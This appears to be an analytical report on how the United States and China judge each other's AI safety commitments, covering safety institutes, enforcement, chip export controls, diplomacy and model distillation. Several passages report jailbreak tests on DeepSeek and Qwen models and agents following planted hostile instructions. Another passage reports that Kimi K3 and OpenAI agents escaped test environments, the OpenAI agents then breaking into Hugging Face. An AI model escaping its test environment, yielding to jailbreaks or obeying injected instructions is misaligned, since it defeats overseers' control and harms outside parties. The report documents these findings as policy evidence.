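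### Institutions for show

The most detailed study of CnAISDA, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Singer, Elmgren and Guest conclude that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad, and they think the government backs it mostly because it wants a part in global discussions. It does not appear to have been built to test frontier models, as the British and American institutes do. In a later article for AI Frontiers, they add that it has no staff or budget of its own and no website in Chinese. It would presumably need a Chinese website if it were meant to influence Chinese companies.

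These weaknesses are serious, but both texts date from 2025, and Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's experts appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, which a small group of Chinese scientists had begun to raise in the late 2010s. CnAISDA's leaders include Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

Some member institutes also do the work that the network doesn't. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, so British researchers would have recognised much of the method. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear.

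Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that three prominent scientists made most of their statements in Chinese, many of them in speeches to Chinese audiences, with no publicity abroad. This suggests that their concern about AI was not a performance for foreigners. One of the three, Huang Tiejun, wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, and he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The essay also criticizes the scientists, calling some of their ideas confused and noting that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research.

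The essay's evidence is about individuals, and their sincerity doesn't show why the state supports them. But China's AI safety institutions may be weak for a less sinister reason than either side assumes. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that independent safety research in China has almost no money. Chinese law puts charities under the leadership of the Party, and no Chinese billionaire has funded AI safety as American donors have. A graduate who worries about AI therefore usually has to find other work. The lack of donors explains the shortage of independent groups better than it explains CnAISDA's missing budget, which the state could easily supply.

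American policy makes China's safety commitments harder to judge. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy, a member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. Non-commercial contact remains legal, but its limits are unclear when the subject is technical. AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage such contact, which would keep researchers from finding out what the academy does.

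### Rules without enforcement

Colville's chatbot tests suggested that companies do apply China's speech rules, which counts against the idea that nobody enforces Chinese AI rules. It is hard to believe both that "safety" in China means censorship and that the rules go unenforced, unless the two beliefs are about different rules.

This doubt is most serious when it concerns tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a pathogen or breaking into computers. China has little binding law on these tests. The AI clause added to its Cybersecurity Law created no legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China. Companies have instead made promises, and two sets of figures show how much they publish about keeping them.

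Concordia AI, which works in Beijing and Singapore, reported in 2026 on the state of AI safety in China. It found that only five of ten leading developers had published safety results with any release over the past year, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and companies had published those results by launch for only nine models, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

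The two findings are compatible. Concordia counted companies and passed any that had published a single result, which is a low bar. SemiAnalysis counted releases, including models from years when hardly anyone published such tests, so its percentage may make current practice look somewhat worse than it is. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, a more damaging result than either of the other two.

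SemiAnalysis acknowledges, however, that companies could have run tests without publishing the results. It gives no comparable figures for American developers, although the leading ones have published safety reports for some major launches. AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

Concordia also found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. The spring 2024 edition of its report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, had counted nearly 15 a month. More papers mean more people who know how to test a model. But a company can ignore the research, and the increase may partly reflect growth in AI research generally.

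Colville doubts that China will enforce rules that conflict with growth. In a second article for the China Media Project, he recalls that provincial governments routinely broke environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s. He also describes a self-driving test car that ran over two pedestrians in Hunan, although China already had standards for such cars. The environmental precedent is stronger evidence, because a single accident could happen even under strict enforcement.

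An American observer may also be unable to see enforcement when it happens. Chinese rules from 2025 require organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the same is true in the United States. The developer Z.ai used to have a list on its website of software flaws its model had found. It has since removed the list and says it will publish future findings through state databases.

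Chinese law may soon require more. A State Council meeting in June 2026 called for better systems for AI testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets this as a sign that Beijing is preparing to control model releases. China has also begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents. For now, though, companies sign up for assessments by CAICT, a state-affiliated research academy, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes, and they can withhold any model they do not want to show.

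### Diplomacy as a bid for influence

The evidence for this doubt comes largely from Chinese official texts. Colville cites the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which he reads as presenting a stronger international position as AI's main benefit, ahead of security and growth. According to an expert commentary published with the 2025 edition of the safety framework, the framework would win international trust, "laying the foundation for Chinese AI to expand globally". The introduction to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) also links the document to diplomacy. The committee wrote it partly to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced at a gathering for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme.

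WAICO fits this pattern. *Forum*, a collection of specialists' views on the Shanghai conference from Stanford's DigiChina project, presents the event as Beijing's chance to pitch an alternative model for global AI development. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted in 2025 that WAICO would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. If so, a body with a much broader purpose would take over from the network that has the safety experts.

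Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that some policy circles in the United States see WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply chains for chips and AI. This is probably a misreading, because China proposed WAICO in July 2025 and the United States didn't launch Pax Silica until that December. The partnership may have influenced how China set up the organisation, but it can't have inspired the idea.

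A government can want both influence and safety. The US AI Safety Institute planned to lead an international network too, and few Americans would have called its concern about AI insincere for that reason. A government that believes its safety rules are good will want others to adopt them, especially if its companies already comply. The official texts do show that Beijing expects safety diplomacy to bring commercial and political benefits, so its willingness to talk is weak evidence of how much it would give up for safety.

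### Chinese models as the danger

The US government has tested this last doubt. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had replaced the US AI Safety Institute, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested AI agents in a simulated environment that contained planted hostile instructions. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions.

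CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and its report combined the security tests with comparisons of performance and price. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. A Chinese reader could reasonably suspect a sales pitch, though that would not make the measurements wrong. A stronger objection is that CAISI tested downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service.

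Colville's second article partly answers this objection, because he tested DeepSeek's own website. He tried a trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier, and DeepSeek's model soon gave him instructions for making weapons and illegal drugs. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave similar answers. OpenAI had closed the loophole long before, and it terminated the testers' accounts after a single attempt. DeepSeek's own technical papers report a jailbreaking rate up to three times that of comparable models. In July 2026 Colville's newsletter AI Under Heaven, which he now writes for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, described tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute got past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards just by asking again.

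American and British testers, an independent analyst and the company have all found the same weakness. Part of the reason is that Chinese companies often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The British institute considers such models especially hard to protect against misuse, whoever makes them. The gap may have narrowed since 2025. The headline finding of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* for the first quarter of 2026 is that safeguards against misuse are improving among frontier models, while safety against loss of control stagnates.

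American policy doesn't always distinguish between carelessly made models that refuse too little and models that serve as weapons of the Chinese state. According to Xiao, the Trump administration has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots on cybersecurity grounds and considered security reviews of Chinese models, while a separate dispute over whether Chinese firms copied American models has led to talk of sanctions. A jailbreaking score doesn't show whether the Party can direct what a company's models do, which is a question about the company.

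The public record on loss of control gives Americans little reason to single out China. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British test environment in August 2026. The month before, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face then analysed the attack with a Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, because the more restricted American models proved less useful. Colville searched Chinese laboratories' technical papers and found no admission of a comparable incident. Chinese agents may have done less harm, or their makers may not have disclosed it.

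### Where the analysts disagree

ChinaTalk describes two claims that circulate about China and AI safety. One is that China cares less about AI risk and regards talk of catastrophe as Western paranoia or a plan to hold China back. The other, which resurfaces whenever Xi gives a speech on the subject, is that China now takes the risk seriously. ChinaTalk finds evidence for both but argues that neither addresses the practical problem of money.

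Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, says in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. She thinks people who call Beijing dismissive overlook how much regulation it is planning. But she expects that after a major incident, China would be more likely to withhold information than to share what happened.

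These analysts disagree partly because they look at different things. Colville examines how the models behave, Singer studies the people and institutions, and Schaefer follows regulation that may be years from taking effect. A country can have worried scientists and ambitious draft laws while its companies release models that are easy to misuse, and this describes China in 2026 fairly well. The analysts do disagree in substance about what the state would do if safety required sacrificing other goals, but they have little evidence on that question.

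The table shows whether the evidence up to October 2026 supports each doubt. Enforcement has two rows because the answer for speech differs from the answer for dangerous AI capabilities.

| Doubt | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety" means censorship | Overstated | Political content heads the list of risks in the national standard, but other rules protect children and address the control of AI agents. |
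| The institutions are for show | Overstated | CnAISDA was set up to represent China abroad, but some of its members test models, and Chinese scientists voice their worries at home. |
| Nobody enforces the rules on content | Overstated | Approved chatbots largely follow the state's line on sensitive subjects. |
| Companies don't test for dangerous abilities as promised | Undetermined | Few publish results, and outsiders can't see private tests. |
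| The diplomacy seeks influence | Supported | Official texts and commentary give status and exports as aims, which doesn't rule out a sincere interest in safety. |
| Chinese models are the danger | Supported for misuse, overstated for loss of control | Several testers found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models, but the best-documented escape involved American agents. |

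## How Beijing judges American safety commitments

Chinese doubts about American safety commitments begin with the US government's public actions, whereas American doubts about China's are mostly about what Americans cannot see, such as whether a company ran certain tests. The US government issued an order on AI safety and revoked it less than fifteen months later, and throughout that time it limited which chips China could buy. Chinese officials, state media and scholars have between them drawn four conclusions: American safety proposals are a way to contain China, Washington stretches "national security" to justify blacklists, American commitments do not outlast an administration, and the United States expects China to accept rules it had no part in writing.

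### What Washington promised and withdrew

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the closest the federal government had come to a binding safety commitment on frontier AI. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report this to the government and share their safety test results. The order gave officials no power to stop a release. The Commerce Department then set up the AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their new models before release.

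President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed another, making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In June Howard Lutnick, his commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre continued to test models and took on the task of resisting foreign regulation that burdens American technology.

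The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, but a Chinese official who reads the whole plan will find safety measures alongside measures for competing with China. The plan directs CAISI to test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and weapons development, and it calls for research into making AI systems easier to understand and control. It also calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

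By the summer of 2026 the US government was also deciding who could use some American models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system in which officials use export controls to decide which models companies may release to everyone, which they may offer only to approved users, and which they must withhold. Trump still rejected broader limits, and in September he called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). In late 2026 the federal government therefore restricted access to some powerful models but left companies largely free to build them.

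Chinese participants in Track 2 talks often say that the United States basically has no AI regulation. The Americans reply that California has a frontier AI law and that federal consumer-protection rules already apply, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in such talks. The reply is correct. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so a Chinese listener might reasonably ask how long California's law will last.

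### The chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It said it wanted to keep China from using the chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and carry out surveillance that violates human rights. It did not mention AI escaping human control. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader aim, saying that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

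The department tightened the rule in October 2023, after the American chip maker Nvidia had designed products for China that fell just below the limits, and again in December 2024. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, it issued a framework that sorted all countries into groups with different access to chips. It also covered the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May, before companies had to comply.

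Trump has treated chips partly as a matter of trade. His administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December he said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent.

### Safety as containment

Chinese officials complain mostly about what the United States does to Chinese companies. At the two governments' first talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese representatives rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*).

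State media have extended the complaint to safety talks. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, has warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times. In November 2026 a China Daily (中国日报) editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*, made the narrower charge that Washington was contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

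Wu Xinbo, who heads the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told a defence forum in Beijing in September 2026 that the United States wanted to use AI dialogue as another way to delay China's development, and he urged great caution (World Journal, *中美博弈新戰場／中學者：美想藉AI對話 拖延中國發展*). In an interview, *王勇：人工智能對話或成中美穩定新支點*, Wang Yong of Peking University said that mutual trust would be hard to build if Washington talked about safety while trying to encircle Chinese AI.

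A government can want to stay ahead of a rival and also want to avoid a disaster that would hurt both, which weakens China Daily's charge of contradiction. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades while Washington negotiated arms control with Moscow. Wang's point still holds because he is talking about trust. Export limits may be consistent with a sincere offer to talk and still make the offer harder to believe.

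According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers believe that Washington has historically sought negotiations that constrain others when its lead in a technology was small, and relied on pressure when the lead was overwhelming. The return to talks in 2026 fits this pattern, since by then several estimates put the best Chinese models only six to eight months behind. The Biden years fit less well. Biden tightened the chip controls in October 2023, when the American lead was larger, but agreed with Xi a month later to hold talks on AI. Because the theory can explain both pressure and negotiation, it is weak evidence of American motives unless someone measures the lead first.

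### Aims, effects and mixed motives

The best way to test the containment reading is to separate the chip controls from the safety proposals, which Chinese commentary often runs together.

The chip controls reach well beyond their stated military aims because the same chips run civilian and military software, so the rules limit commercial buyers too. This was foreseeable, and Sullivan's remark suggests that some officials welcomed it. "Containment" describes the controls fairly well, though it fits Trump's version less well, since a government determined above all else to hold China back would not sell exceptions for a share of the revenue.

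How much the controls have slowed China is uncertain, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without them. Geopolitechs cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who thinks they worked at first but that Chinese companies soon adapted through better software. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) gives limited computing power as one reason Chinese developers think rapidly self-improving AI is still a long way off. If so, the controls have unintentionally made the danger that worries many Americans seem more remote in China, while giving Chinese companies a reason to hurry.

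By contrast, the main duties in Biden's 2023 AI safety order fell on American companies. The licensing that MacCarthy describes also falls mainly on those companies and costs them sales. It is hard to explain as a plot against China alone, although he says officials acted partly because they suspected that groups in China would use American models to attack critical infrastructure.

Still, the two aims are often mixed. The 2023 order also told the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. Before the 2026 talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Keeping such models from terrorists would benefit both countries. But because open-weight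 models are so common in China, a limit on releasing them would hurt Chinese companies more than OpenAI.

Geopolitechs gives two reasons Washington might want China to adopt restrictions even if the American ones are sincere. If American companies must wait for a review before each release, Chinese competitors will catch up faster. And if only one country restricts access to its most dangerous models, a terrorist group can get an equivalent from the other. Because competitive advantage and safety both lead to the same proposal, a Chinese negotiator can't tell from the proposal which one motivates it.

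The suspicion extends to testing. Some Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies, and Geopolitechs expects Beijing to reject any inspection of a model's weights and code. The fear has some basis. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have argued that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They were trying to persuade sceptical Americans that talks are worthwhile, but Chinese officials can also read their argument.

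China's own export policy shows that such mixtures are ordinary. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's list of controlled technologies, and the draft covers 23 kinds of AI technology. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), defended the draft against the charge that China was closing its doors. Companies could not export models trained on core national data and would need a licence to export some others. The draft uses measurable thresholds, such as 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's revoked order. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through apps and online services, and companies would get almost automatic approval to publish models as open source.

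The article contrasts this with the United States, which it accuses of sorting buyers by country and by camp. But it also says the draft offers easier terms for technology sharing among members of WAICO, the international AI body based in Shanghai. That is a milder form of sorting by camp. The article also expects the new system to cut off transfers that endanger national security and give China a greater say in global rules. If the Chinese list can serve both security and influence, then an advantage to the United States does not prove that American safety concerns are false.

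### "National security" as a reason for everything

Xi Jinping himself made this complaint in Shanghai in July 2026, when he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others", in The Korea Times' translation. He named no country, but World Journal's *暗批美國？習近平WAIC大會致詞* (2026) noted that outside observers widely took the remark as criticism of the United States.

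Xi's remark is hard to translate because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security." *習近平出席WAIC* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), reports that he made it while discussing how to keep AI *anquan* and controllable. He asked governments to guard against misuse and keep AI under human control, then warned them against stretching *guojia anquan*, national security. These sound like two subjects in English, but in Chinese he was saying that one kind of *anquan* is necessary and that governments can abuse another.

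In an article that September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused "relevant countries" of using blacklists, technology controls, monopolised standards and closed-source models to hold others back in the name of "safeguarding national security", according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*.

Scholars make the argument more generally. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, says Washington has moved from governing innovation to strategic competition, and warns that too much "securitisation" of technology deepens mistrust. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in AI Safety in China, says AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers.

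The strongest evidence for Chinese doubts about American safety commitments is the Commerce Department's blacklisting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. The department gave military grounds, but the academy also brings Chinese scientists together with foreign scientists who worry about AI. The Wire China (2025) expected the listing to make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. The military grounds could be valid despite the academy's safety role, but the department could have made an explicit exception for technical work on safety, and it did not.

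The H20 agreement is also awkward for Washington, because a payment to the Treasury in August 2025 did not reduce any threat the chip had posed to American security in April. Perhaps officials had decided the threat was small, or that selling China an older chip would keep its companies dependent on American technology. Either would be a respectable reason, but it would mean the original security argument had been negotiable.

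China stretches the term "security" at least as far as the United States does. The first risk on Chen's list is that "hostile forces" will use AI to spread rumours and harmful information that threaten China's political system and ideology. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip that Beijing had complained of being denied. A year later, according to MacCarthy, Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that would allow American surveillance. Some of these fears may be justified, but these examples weaken the idea that only Washington treats commercial technology as a security issue.

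### Promises that end with a presidency

Many Chinese observers doubt that any American commitment will last. Geopolitechs reports that they worry about Congress as well as elections. Even if a president sincerely wants an agreement, a successor may abandon it after China has made its concessions. Some also fear that future American politicians would use the agreement to accuse China of hiding something or breaking its word.

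A Chinese analyst could easily conclude from the record that the United States keeps its restrictions on China but drops those on its own companies. Biden's AI safety order lasted less than fifteen months, and his framework for sorting countries lasted about four. Renaming the safety institute CAISI changed less than revoking the order did, because CAISI still tests models. The chip controls have exceptions, but they have lasted longer than the safety order did, under presidents from both parties.

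This doubt is about whether the United States can keep its commitments, and it does not imply that they were made in bad faith. Biden may have meant everything in his order, but he could not bind his successor because he had acted without a law from Congress. Trump had promised during the campaign to revoke the order. An American negotiator could address the doubt by seeking a statute or a treaty, though either would be hard to get.

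Some Chinese experts go further and conclude from the missing federal law that Americans do not really fear frontier AI. If they did, these experts say, the United States would regulate itself before asking anything of others and would stop racing ahead at full speed. The point about regulation is fair, since many safety rules would cost American companies little. The racing is weaker evidence, because a government that fears disaster may also fear being the only one to slow down, as in the Stag Hunt.

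### Rules written in someone else's room

American officials did not invite China to the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes, which they organised in San Francisco in November 2024. China had no such institute then, as CnAISDA, the network that now represents it abroad, appeared only in February 2025. But that cannot have been the whole reason for leaving China out, because Australia was a founding member of the international network and did not announce an institute of its own until late 2025.

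Beijing wants an equal role in setting AI standards, according to Lim's *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026). Cai says that China would not accept being folded into "frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". Yuyuan Tantian's article on the "low-hanging fruit" of cooperation, *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), argues that if the United States led the writing of global standards without China, few others would accept them and they would be hard to apply. The article also complains that the Western AI safety community includes very few Chinese people, although its members can hardly discuss governance without discussing China.

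These complaints fit 2024 better than 2026. China attended the first global summit on AI safety, in Britain in November 2023, and signed its declaration along with the United States. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement and the United States refused. The United States is not forcing its rules on anyone through statements it refuses to sign. Meanwhile, China has been writing rules elsewhere. By World Journal's count, 29 countries, including Russia and Kazakhstan, signed up as founding members of WAICO in July 2026.

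American export rules are the exception because they affect Chinese companies, and Chinese officials had no say in them. But export controls are unilateral by nature, and China's draft list would be too.

### Distrust and willingness to talk

Most of the people quoted here want talks anyway. Wu Xinbo, who warned that the United States might use dialogue to delay China, also said that the two countries should consider a set of rules together because they hold nine-tenths of the world's AI capability. Yuyuan Tantian described measures to keep AI from terrorists and a channel for reporting AI incidents as "low-hanging fruit". Xiao Qian told Yuyuan Tantian that both would serve China's interests.

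Li Yan's view is especially interesting because she heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank under the Ministry of State Security. Before the September summit, she objected in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 雙方為何需建立安全紅線？* to decoupling and to the excessive use of security arguments. But she wrote that Washington increasingly understood that no country could handle AI's risks alone, and that this was why it kept signalling an interest in talks. On this account, the American offer comes from a real change of view, which is nearly the opposite of what Wu suspects. She even thought China could learn from American experience in deploying frontier models safely.

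After the summit Li went further, asking in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* whether the two countries can find a way to control the pace of development together. Only weeks earlier, according to Lee, the Foreign Ministry had dismissed an American company head's call for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering".

Li calls the situation a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which nobody will pause alone for fear of losing the initiative. She proposes dialogue to reduce misjudgement, but better communication would not be enough to resolve a strict Prisoner's Dilemma. Her remedy better suits a Stag Hunt, in which each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. She may have been using "Prisoner's Dilemma" loosely.

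Xiao Qian's *Beyond the AI Race* argues that the race narrative encourages policymakers to treat even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive moves. She finds this narrative in both countries, so her argument also applies to any Chinese official who assumes that every American safety proposal is a trap.

The official line may explain some of these scholars' enthusiasm, since Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to start talks. It can't explain all of it, because Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called for reviving the official dialogue that January, and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying had urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in February. Tsinghua researchers had already proposed topics for the earlier round of talks, in an article that CSIS translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. Scholars who oppose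 talks altogether may also find it harder to publish than they did before May, so the published articles may not be a fair sample of Chinese opinion.

China might not accept a slowdown even if it fully trusted American motives. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers see no reason to slow down for a crisis they consider distant, and that they worry more about unrest, false images of leaders and harm to children. Americans who attribute this position to fear of containment are misreading a disagreement about the danger.

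The table shows how well the evidence up to November 2026 supports each of the Chinese doubts. Containment has two rows because the evidence on the chip controls and the evidence on the safety proposals lead to different conclusions.

| Doubt | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The chip controls are meant to contain China | Largely supported | The stated aims are military, but a senior official wanted the largest possible lead and the rules limit commercial buyers. Trump has since sold exceptions. |
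| Safety proposals are a way to contain China | Overstated | Some would cost Chinese companies more, but Washington has also restricted American companies' models. |
| Washington stretches "national security" | Supported | It blacklisted an academy involved in safety exchanges and traded a chip restriction for revenue. China also uses the term very broadly. |
| American commitments do not outlast an administration | Supported | Trump revoked Biden's safety order on his first day, though government testing continued. |
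| China must accept rules it did not write | Supported for 2024, overstated for 2026 | American officials left China out of the San Francisco meeting, but Washington has since stepped back from some global rule-making while China has expanded its own. |

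## Whether AI companies are seen as speaking for their states

Companies build most of the advanced AI in both countries, so officials in Washington and Beijing often have to judge the other country by what its companies say and do. If a Chinese company copies an American model, its decision may reflect Beijing's plans or only its own budget. When the head of an American company warns of disaster, he may be stating his own view, promoting his products or delivering a message that suits Washington.

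### The belief in a unified rival

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argues that people tend to see other governments as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are. An official knows from daily experience how much of his own government's conduct comes from accidents, quarrels between departments and orders that nobody carried out. But he sees only what a rival government does, and a plan seems to explain it best. If two parts of the rival government contradict each other, he is more likely to suspect deception than confusion.

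On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without asking Moscow. President Kennedy and his advisers took this for a deliberate escalation by the Kremlin. It is even easier to mistake a company's actions for its government's policy, because companies are not under military command and do many things for reasons unrelated to foreign policy.

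Jervis describes a tendency, and some rivals really do coordinate, so his claim can't settle any particular case. An observer who says that a company acts for Beijing may mean that Beijing ordered what the company did, knew about it, or could have stopped it. The last is usually the easiest to show, but it is the weakest evidence of what Beijing wants.

### Beijing's power over Chinese companies

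The American case for seeing Chinese AI companies as speaking for their state begins with Chinese law. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and assist state intelligence work. Under rules from 2021, makers of software and network equipment have two days to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry, so the state may learn of a flaw before anyone has repaired it. Companies must also provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate, and the Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever at least three members work. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

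Beijing could use these powers to obtain a company's data or to stop a release. It already controls political speech in the companies' products, as Colville's chatbot tests showed. But none of this shows that officials direct AI research from day to day. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* goes further when it urges Americans "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". This wording attributes the models' progress to the Party, although most of the models that are catching up belong to private companies.

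Chinese AI companies have many commercial motives. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, whose founder paid for its early work. In 2024 DeepSeek cut its prices so far that Alibaba, ByteDance and others had to follow. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and have had to satisfy investors since. Companies carrying out a single plan would have little reason to undercut each other, but Beijing has often encouraged fierce competition in industries it favours. Zhipu also took money from state-backed funds before it went public.

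Conflicts are better evidence of independence, because a company that only did what the state wanted would never need punishing. Ant Group and Didi both clashed with Chinese regulators, though neither took the state to court. In November 2020 regulators halted a record share sale by Ant, a payments company, ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. Didi, a ride-hailing company, listed in New York in June 2021, although officials had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days they had its app removed from Chinese app stores, and a year later they fined it about 8 billion yuan.

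The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that the company returned to Nvidia's chips for training after repeated technical failures. DeepSeek tried to follow the officials' preference, but its need for a working model limited how far it could.

Chinese companies have interests of their own, but they lose when they openly defy the state. Americans who say that Beijing can override these companies are right, but that does not mean Beijing wanted whatever they did before it stepped in.

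### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had distilled their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote in April of coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection.

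The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed accusation on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the earlier three companies, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Moonshot, for example, allegedly used "significant" data from Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3.

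The accusation affects how Americans see Chinese safety commitments, even though copying a model is not itself a safety failure. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others pledged in December 2024 to test their models. An American who believes these companies secretly broke their suppliers' terms of use has some reason to wonder whether they keep that pledge.

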